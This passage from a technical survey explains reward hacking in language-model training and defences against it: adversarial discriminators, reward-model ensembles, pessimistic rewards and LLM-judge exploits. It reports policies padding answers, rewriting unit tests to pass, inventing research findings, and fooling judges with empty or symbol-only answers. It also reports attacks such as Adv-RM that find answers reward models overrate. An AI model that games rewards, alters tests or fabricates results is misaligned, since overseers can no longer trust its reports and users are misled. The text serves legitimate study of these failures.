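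The cart example suggests how this could happen. If the teacher's answers are slightly more detailed than the student's, a score that rises with detail separates the two, and nothing in the training data makes it stop rising at the teacher's level.

The student's training algorithm, GRPO, makes even small errors of this kind matter. For each prompt, it subtracts the average score of the eight answers from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes the constant that the pairwise loss leaves undetermined for each prompt. But after the division, two answers with scores of 2.00 and 2.01 have the same effect on the student as two with scores of 2 and 12. If the answers are otherwise equally good, even a tiny preference for length can push the student towards longer ones.

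The experiment is good evidence that a frozen discriminator can badly misjudge answers unlike its training data, and that a student can find the error quickly. It is weaker evidence about how the co-trained discriminator scores such answers. That discriminator may also have overrated very long answers at first, then lowered their scores as the student's answers began to grow. Alternatively, its student may never have produced answers long enough to reveal whether it overrated them. Scoring each student's answers with the other student's discriminator would help to separate these explanations.

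The two discriminators were also trained differently. The frozen one was trained for two passes on answers from a single unchanging student, so it may have learned more of that student's quirks.

Co-training did not completely remove the drift towards longer answers. On the main test, the 7-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 345 tokens before distillation and 414 after. Ye and colleagues also required answers of acceptable length when they chose which checkpoint to report. Padded answers like these are an example of reward hacking but not of unsafe behaviour.

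### Bringing back earlier failures

A co-trained discriminator can still lose the ability to detect mistakes that the student has stopped making. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues at Meta drew half of the discriminator's negatives from earlier versions of the student. Their September 2026 method keeps a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student. The discriminator's batches stay the same size, and the student trains only on its newest answers.

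They illustrate the effect with a prompt that has two kinds of answer. The teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal score of an answer is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the probability among the negatives, plus a constant. With only fresh negatives, A therefore outscores B by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

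Suppose that earlier students gave each answer half the time. If half the negatives come from them, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01

The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores change less in response to the student's latest shift towards B. With only two kinds of answer, however, this doesn't affect the student, because GRPO rescales both score gaps to the same size. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the pool affects the student only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores.

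With three kinds of answer, it can change their order. The table applies the same formula to made-up figures for a student that has just switched from hallucinating to refusing.

| Answer | Teacher | Student now | Earlier students | Ideal score, fresh negatives | Ideal score, half from history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 5% | 1% | 49% | 1.61 | −1.61 |
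| Refusal | 5% | 49% | 1% | −2.28 | −1.61 |

When the discriminator's negatives all come from the current student, a hallucination scores higher than a correct answer, because the student now hallucinates less often than the teacher. The reward then pushes the student back towards hallucinating. When half the negatives come from earlier versions of the student, both kinds of bad answer score well below the correct one.

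Ma and colleagues tested the pool on two students, with three language models as graders and four sets of prompts. It improved on fresh negatives in all 24 combinations. The average gain for each student and grader was between 1.0 and 2.0 points, on a scale where 50 means as good as a reference answer. The 24 results are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers, and each student had only three training runs per method. Still, the gain is large compared with what adversarial training had achieved without the pool. For one student and grader, the score was 42.5 with supervised training, 42.6 with fresh negatives and 43.9 with the pool.

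The discriminator also became steadier. Before each of 748 updates, Ma and colleagues measured how often it preferred the teacher's answer to the student's newest one. That share briefly fell below half six times with fresh negatives and once with the pool. These counts come from a single run of each method, and each discriminator faced a different student, so an easier student could account for some of the difference.

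The pool holds only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, so when a student returns to a mistake after 50 steps, the discriminator may not have trained on that mistake for some time.

### Learning from reference answers alone

A longer memory proved important in a related use of discriminators. Many tasks, such as writing a financial analysis, have many good examples but no automatic way to check whether a new answer is good. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models to reason on such tasks using only expert answers. Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it is given this answer and the expert's, reasons about both, and either says which is the expert's or declares a tie.

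The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward for declaring a tie. The policy earns 1 when the critic picks its answer as the expert's, and some reward for a tie. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, one of the values Cai and colleagues tried, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55%. The policy then gets a steady reward for matching the expert, instead of one that depends on a random guess.

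During training, the policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. To counter this, Cai and colleagues stored every past answer and drew half of the critic's examples from this store. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy with the store and 35.4% without it. Without the store, adversarial training was therefore no better than supervised training on the same expert answers, which gave 35.7%.

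In October 2026, Bou and colleagues used a similar approach, which they call Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Their judge is a separate model that can be much larger than the policy. It receives one answer at a time, without the policy's reasoning, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the label "reference". Badly formatted answers get a reward of zero.

The table compares RARO and RAL with supervised training on the same reference answers and with reinforcement learning from an automatic check of correctness. Neither method used the check in training. For Countdown-Code, a programming puzzle, the figures are average rewards, and a well-formed but wrong solution receives a reward of 0.2. The other figures are accuracies.

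| Task | Method | Supervised training | Learned judge | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | RARO | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems (7B model) | RARO | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Four-digit multiplication | RAL | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code | RAL | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Molecular formulas | RAL | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

RAL matched or beat the automatic check on all three tasks, though Bou and colleagues trained it for longer. RAL also needed a capable judge. On Countdown-Code, the best judge had 32 billion parameters and the policy had 1.7 billion. A judge the size of the policy reached only 71.8%.

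This dependence on size suggests that a judge's scores depend on more than its adversarial training. A large language model can already do some arithmetic before it is trained on any reference answers, unlike a robot's discriminator, which starts from random weights. Bou and colleagues found that larger judges gave more credit to wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. Such knowledge could help a judge score answers unlike any in its training data, although these experiments checked only answers that the policy wrote.

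RARO's critic was useful even after its training had ended. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each mathematics problem and used the critic to pick one by knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. The tournament compared policy answers with each other, whereas the critic had trained on pairs of one expert answer and one policy answer. But the 16 answers were typical of a policy the critic had trained with, and choosing among them exposes far fewer of its errors than training a policy for hundreds of steps towards whatever it scores highly.

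### Oysters and invented results

Bou and colleagues also compared a co-trained judge with a frozen one. The policy had to write abstracts of research papers. The reference abstracts all came from biomedicine, but the policy's instructions did not mention this. The frozen judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model prompted to pick the real abstract from a pair containing one real and one generated abstract. Its prompt stated that the real papers were biomedical.

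The policy's reward from the frozen judge rose steadily. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in environmental toxicology. With a co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied at the end as at the start.

The frozen and co-trained judges were different models. The frozen one compared pairs of abstracts, while the co-trained one scored them singly, and only the co-trained one had learned from the reference set. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of freezing less cleanly than the one by Ye and colleagues. However, a lack of knowledge does not explain the frozen judge's failure. Bou and colleagues used the same Haiku model as the frozen judge, with a different prompt, to measure how many abstracts were biomedical, and it classified few of the frozen-judge policy's abstracts as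 biomedical.

For their hardest task, writing abstracts of grant proposals from a title alone, Bou and colleagues added a store of old answers and updated the reward gradually. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered as the policy found new ways to fool it. Its accuracy on old abstracts stayed high, so it was not forgetting how to detect them. When biomedical researchers saw a real abstract beside one from the trained policy, they mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. With abstracts from three leading commercial models, they did so 21% to 37% of the time.

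The abstracts were convincing partly because they described preliminary findings. One reported that a new kidney treatment had worked better in mice than the most advanced drug in clinical development. The policy was given only a title, so it invented the result. Real proposals often include such results, and a discriminator trained only to recognise real proposals does not learn to penalise false ones. The policy was instructed to write a plausible abstract, so inventing findings was consistent with its task. The same training would be dangerous in a tool that people relied on for facts, and a better discriminator would not fix the problem, because the invented findings help the abstracts resemble real proposals.

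### Guarding against another reward's errors

A discriminator can also correct errors in a different reward. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Their main reward came from networks that had learned to tell a melody's own chords from the chords of other songs. The negative examples were therefore human-written chords and probably included few monotonous sequences. The model learned to repeat a few simple chords that go with almost anything.

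Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the policy's chords with those of real songs. It takes only the chords as input, and they added its reward, −log(1 − D), to the other rewards. The table gives results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
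|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 36.8% | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 49.7% | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 72.7% | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems and found that the one with the discriminator adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier system without one. One participant described the earlier system as repeating "the same two chords".

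This discriminator was frozen for most of the training. After a warm-up of 200 policy updates, it was updated only when its average reward to the policy rose above 1, which corresponds to D of about 0.63. That led to 27 discriminator updates over the remaining 800 policy updates. Bou and colleagues use a similar rule that usually skips the discriminator's update when it already separates the two kinds of answer easily. Both rules are meant to keep the discriminator from becoming too strong for the policy to learn from. They also suggest that constant updating is unnecessary, provided the discriminator is trained again once the policy starts to fool it.

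The full reward also included fixed penalties for faults such as long silences and invalid output. When Wu and colleagues removed these penalties, the discriminator did not prevent the policy from producing sequences that broke the basic chord format, even though no real song in the data does so. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed this. One possible reason the discriminator was not enough is that its reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. An obviously fake sequence loses the bonus for realism but can still earn the full reward for harmony.

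### Cheating on a test

*Right in the Right Way*, from July 2026, avoids this problem by multiplying the two rewards. In its version of Countdown-Code, the policy receives a number puzzle and a file that tests the solution, and has to return a solution file and the test file. It can pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test. The reward is the discriminator's score, D, if the returned solution passes the returned test, and zero otherwise. The discriminator sees both files and learns from examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

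When passing the test was the only reward, the policy rewrote the test instead of solving the puzzle. Even with a penalty for straying from the starting model, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tried. With the discriminator, the cheating rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles the policy really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating appeared around step 30 of training with the discriminator but soon faded. The paper attributes this decline to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating as the policy's output once it became common.

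Multiplying the two rewards worked better than adding them, because when they were added, a cheat that the discriminator had detected still earned the reward for passing. Wang and colleagues had also found that multiplying worked better than adding when they combined a discriminator with a support score.

The protection depends on the examples, and a tenth of the o4-mini examples also cheated. Suppose cheating is the only difference between the examples and the policy's passing answers. If 90% of those answers cheat, an ideal discriminator's output, D, is 0.1 for a cheat and 0.9 for an honest solution. If only 1% cheat, D is 0.91 for a cheat and 0.48 for an honest solution, so cheating earns a higher reward until it is as common in the policy's answers as in the examples. The measured cheating rate stayed well below 10%. Either the real discriminator scored cheats lower than an ideal one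 would, or training ended before cheating could return.

A discriminator that guards against one kind of reward hacking can introduce another. In a story-writing task, *Right in the Right Way* first gave the discriminator the full text of each story. The discriminator relied heavily on length to distinguish human stories from the policy's, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely as the policy and discriminator adapted to each other. When the discriminator instead received short summaries of plot, style and tone, training was steadier and the policy's stories won more comparisons against human ones.

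## Ensemble disagreement and adversarial examples for reward models

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually fit a reward model to pairs of answers with the pairwise loss, freeze it, and train a policy to score highly under it. Most also penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point (the KL penalty). If the frozen reward model overrates some unusual kind of answer, it will keep overrating such answers no matter how often the policy writes them.

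Developers want a warning when a score is unreliable. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common warning is disagreement within an ensemble. They train several reward models and treat the spread of the models' scores for an answer as the uncertainty. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

### Equal accuracy, different favourites

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much such models differ. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

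These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on an ordinary test, but when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time. The summaries that one model scored highest also got clearly lower scores from models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate the same summaries. Training a policy against one of the models reduced agreement further.

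Reward models can disagree even when they share nearly all their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, a 2025 paper, trained ten scoring heads, with about 2,000 weights each, on top of one language model. The heads learned from the same data but gave different scores to the same answers.

### Three ways to combine the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for turning several scores into one reward. The reward is either the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to three made-up answers, with λ = 0.5.

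| Answer | Five members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flawed, and one member detects it | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Flawed, and no member detects it | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one, and the two conservative rules correct this. All three rules rank the third answer first.

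The members' scores must share a common scale to be compared this way. The pairwise loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, so one member might score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its preferences, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They first tested best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest reward is kept. With the two conservative rules, they found no reward hacking even when n was 12,500. With noisy labels, the true score of the chosen answers was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

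The ensembles worked less well when they were used to train a policy. The conservative rules reduced reward hacking, but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping the hacking required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula:

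r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

E averages over the members' scores, and β sets the degree of caution. As β increases from zero to infinity, the result moves from the lowest score to the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β).

The variance rule can go wrong when the scores do not follow a bell curve. In the second row of the table, raising λ to 2 would give a reward of −6, far below any member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71% for five members, so two answers can receive very different penalties even when the models are equally uncertain about them.

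### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found real cases like the table's third row. They trained policies against ensembles of five models with different pretraining, and against the individual members:

- An assistant trained to be helpful began to write lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
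- A policy trained to summarise Reddit posts doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the posts.
- A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

Ensembles still helped on average. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A second judge, which had not trained on these data, revealed more reward hacking in the trained policies. Coste and colleagues' more optimistic results may partly reflect a similar problem, because they used a reward model in place of human judgement, and it could share a preference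 for, say, long answers with the ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move its answers to a region where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the cart example, five linear discriminators would all give high scores at x = −10.

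Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem mathematically. Suppose each member's error is c + u, where c is an error that all members share and u is the member's own. If these parts are independent and there are J members, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

The shared error c does not appear in the second line. For five members with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25, the disagreement is 0.2 and the variance of the mean's error is 1.05. With Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 4, the disagreement is 16 times as large, but the variance of the mean's error is only 0.8.

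Adding members does little to reduce a shared error. If the correlation between members' errors is ρ, then J members are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2.

No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the members of an ensemble share. If all five members score an answer 3, its true quality may be 3, or it may be 0 and every member may have overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab conclude that developers need an outside measure of quality. However, the random errors in that measure look exactly like a shared error in the ensemble. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as an automatic check of correctness and a judge from outside the ensemble, would solve this.

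### A policy that searches for errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, put disagreement to a different use. Their method, Adv-RM, came from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. It trains a second policy to write answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ is the other model's score, this policy maximises

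R₁ − λ · R₂

with λ between 8 and 12. An answer earns this reward only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the policy gets a much lower reward.

The unequal weights matter because two models can give the same good answer different scores. A large λ pushes the search towards answers that the second model scores very low. In a test with a simulated true reward, the attack succeeded on 93% of prompts by a strict standard, but on only 16% when Bukharin and colleagues dropped the unequal weights.

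They attacked three of the leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the policy's answer to an ordinary one but the judges preferred the ordinary one. The table gives success rates according to human judges, who compared about 50 pairs per method. The last column shows a poor answer that scored well.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | Training a policy for too long | Swapping in synonyms | Poor answer that scored well |
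|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 13% | Has nonsense in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% | 18% | Has no punctuation |

These reward errors are severe, though the answers are useless rather than dangerous. Language-model judges were less consistent than human judges. On the 70-billion-parameter model, Adv-RM's success rate was 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 24% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues note that the adversarial answers may fool these judges too.

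Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, but the search method makes this result likely. In the attack on the 340-billion-parameter model, the 70-billion-parameter model supplied R₂, so the policy lost reward for any answer that both models overrated. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models have few errors in common. Bukharin and colleagues list as a limitation that the method can miss answers that every model overrates.

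### When disagreement indicates poor quality

An uncertainty penalty rests on the assumption that answers with more disagreement tend to be worse. To test this, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models with different random seeds on a larger model's preferences, and treated the larger model's scores as the true quality. The correlation between uncertainty and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers, which made uncertainty almost useless as a guide, but −0.70 on the answers that Adv-RM's search produced.

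The direction of the disagreement may explain much of the difference. Two models can disagree about an ordinary answer because one overrates or underrates it, so a large gap does not indicate a bad answer. The answers found by search all have above-average first scores, so a large gap means that the second score is low. The −0.70 is then mostly evidence that the second model gives low scores to answers that the first overrates.

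Bukharin and colleagues first define uncertainty as the spread of the two scores but redefine it as R₁ − λR₂ before the test, which complicates this reading. For the answers found by the search, the change matters little because both measures rise as the second score falls. For ordinary answers, the redefined measure depends mostly on the second model's score, so a correlation near zero would mean that this score barely tracked quality. That would be surprising for a model trained to predict quality.

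Taken at face value, the results count against subtracting a penalty from every answer. Suppose two ordinary answers have mean scores of 1.0 and 0.9 and spreads of 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting the spread gives 0.6 and 0.8, which reverses their order. If spread is unrelated to quality among such answers, these reversals only add noise to training. A penalty could instead begin at a threshold u₀:

r − λ · max(0, u − u₀)

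Bukharin and colleagues treat an answer as adversarial if its uncertainty is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. A penalty with the same threshold would affect only about 2.5% of ordinary answers if their uncertainty follows a bell curve. They did not try such a penalty. They concluded that penalising uncertainty directly is not ideal, and used the threshold to select training examples.

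The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the two correlations suggest, because the search selected answers for their disagreement. A sample with a wider range of disagreement tends to show a stronger correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. But the wider range is unlikely to explain the whole change. If quality fell linearly with disagreement and the random variation around the line stayed the same, disagreement would have to vary about 20 times as widely to change the correlation from −0.05 to −0.70.

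A bigger problem is that an ordinary policy is trained to maximize reward rather than disagreement, so it may find answers that both models overrate, such as the long summaries and the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Adv-RM's sample excludes such answers by design, so its correlation cannot show how well a threshold would work on them. A more direct test would be to train a policy against one reward model in the usual way and measure the correlation at several stages of training.

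### Retraining on the answers that fooled the model

Adv-RM then uses the adversarial answers it finds as training data. Each one becomes the rejected answer in a new pair, with an above-average ordinary answer to the same prompt as the chosen one. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

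Nobody checks the labels of the new pairs. If the second model wrongly gives a low score to an unusual but good answer, the new reward model learns to reject it. Human judges did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on Nemotron 340B. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers resemble one another.

With real preference data, a policy trained on the new reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. In the simulated setting, its best true score was only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that it did not get much worse as training continued. A developer who already knows when to stop training would therefore gain little, but finding that moment requires a reliable measure of quality. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test,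 barely reflected the improvement, rising only from 83.3 to 84.0. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

A reward model may still have errors after a search finds none, because a different search might find some. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that newer, highly ranked reward models gave random gibberish low scores but usually scored gibberish from a deliberate search above good reference answers. This fits the selection argument, since only the deliberate search was designed to raise the score.

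### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, lower the scores of overrated answers without using an ensemble. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

E[r(best of n)] − E[r(reference answer)] + β · (preference loss)

At each step, a fixed policy generates n answers to a prompt, and training lowers the score of the one the current reward model ranks highest, relative to a reference answer. The last term of the objective keeps the model consistent with the preference data. The first two terms train the reward model much like a discriminator, with the highest-scoring answers as the negatives.

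On Reddit summaries, answers picked with the pessimistic model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original model. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. This policy moved far from the data but generally performed at least as well as policies from standard methods, so distance from the data does not always mean poor quality. However, PET's guarantee applies only to best-of-n sampling, and compares it only with policies whose answers the dataset covers. A policy that trains for a long time may find answers that the fixed policy would almost never write, and by then the reward model is no longer being trained.

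In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how unfamiliar each answer is. Like the support estimators in control, their method trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed one, and uses the small network's error as a penalty. The fixed network is part of the reward model, so the error reflects features that the reward model uses. They trained the small network on ordinary answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy when the program picks one of 512 answers.

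| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Replacing the reward model's features with a random network, as RED does, worked less well. At the best weight on GSM8K, it gave 74.9% instead of 81.0%.

This penalty helps even though it applies to every answer. The advice to penalise only high uncertainty may not apply here, because the penalty measures unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, and in problems with one correct solution, a typical answer may be more likely to be right. On the last two tests, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than any method that used the reward. The reward model was evidently a poor guide there, so the results may not carry over to a stronger one, or to tasks such as fiction, where the most typical answer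 is rarely the best.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to change how much the policy learns from each answer. To show why this is needed, the paper gives an example of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A wordy answer wrongly scores 20, a good one scores 8, and the four average 9. GRPO compares each score with the average, so it discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the wordy one.

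One proposed reward model predicts a range for each answer's true reward, and answers with wide ranges have less influence on training. In reported experiments, this reduced reward hacking on three preference datasets with little overhead. There is also a proof that the ranges contain the true reward as often as intended, but it assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the data used to calibrate the ranges. A policy in training breaks that assumption once it starts writing new kinds of answers, and the width of the range is then itself an extrapolation.

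Caution can also backfire if developers apply it to the policy instead of the reward. Some developers first train a policy on fixed data and keep it close to a reference model, hoping to make later training safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, making this first stage more conservative led to more reward hacking once the policy began learning from its own answers.

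In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for the reward model's errors while the policy trains. Periodically, a language model reads the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies these penalties to every new answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside tests. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results.

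Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviour they had discovered, and the penalties still helped, so correcting the known errors was not enough. Their method can also catch an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble, if the language model writing the penalties does not share it.

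## Which errors of an LLM judge a policy finds

An LLM judge can make errors that no human grader would. Many tasks have a reference answer but no simple program that can compare it with the policy's answer. Developers then use a language model to judge whether the two match, and reward the policy each time it judges that they do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined such judges after one of their training runs went wrong. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained a phrase announcing a solution but no solution, yet the judge kept accepting them as correct.

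Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten answers without content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any one answer on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
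| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned with truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Some newer judges still have such flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two models released that year. One accepted a single symbol on 84.7% of mathematics problems but rejected nearly everything else they tried, and the other accepted almost nothing.

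The last row of the table shows the remedy that Zhao and colleagues proposed. They took an existing dataset of 160,000 answers labelled for correctness. For 20,000 of its questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task. They labelled these fragments as incorrect and fine-tuned a judge on all 180,000 examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement over the original Qwen model, cutting the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the fragments removed most of what was left. The fragments were full sentences, but training on them also made the judge better at rejecting quite different answers, namely blank spaces and punctuation. Its agreement with human graders on ordinary answers hardly changed. However, the test covered only ten known answers, and a policy in training can try others.

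### Flaws that a policy leaves alone

A judge can have a serious flaw that a policy never exploits. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with two judges, a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same model fine-tuned to check answers. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy began to fool the fine-tuned judge with single symbols and long gibberish, and the policy's real accuracy collapsed.

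The policy did not exploit the original model, even though that model accepted nearly a quarter of the meaningless symbols that Huang and colleagues gave it directly. They suggested that the policy was not strong enough to exploit the flaw. Lyu and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation: training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge then accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewarded answers per training step the pattern's exposure:

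exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of answers the policy writes in each step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. The table shows this calculation for two patterns from one of their runs, with N = 256.

| Pattern | p | FPR | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority and declares the answer correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
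| Declares the answer correct and mentions an unstated proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The second pattern is the judge's worse flaw, but the first initially earns more than twice as many rewards. The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 60 and never exploited the second.

### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Even if a judge accepted every such answer, the policy would receive about eight rewards for them in a run of 300 steps.

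They therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning set contained 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, and they replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these with each pattern. They trained three versions of the policy, so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage. A pattern that a judge readily accepted was common in one version and rare in another, which separates the effects of p and FPR.

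The 36 main runs used seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges, easy or hard problems, and the three versions of the policy.
- 9 runs tested the other three judges on hard problems.
- 3 runs were controls without planted patterns.

The policy answered a set of test problems every ten steps. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers that followed it had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 of the main runs.

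They made ten more runs with predictions recorded in advance. In six, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure would rank a different one first than either p or FPR would. In the other four, they repeated a main run but used a program to reject one pattern, as if a developer had fixed that flaw. The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern that the policy exploited first.

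| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two planted patterns (6) | One pattern blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| p alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns overstate how often the simpler measures would fail in ordinary training, because Lyu and colleagues chose those runs to make the measures disagree. The 12 main runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. Still, exposure gave the correct prediction in 21 of 22 runs. In five of the main runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest p nor the highest FPR.

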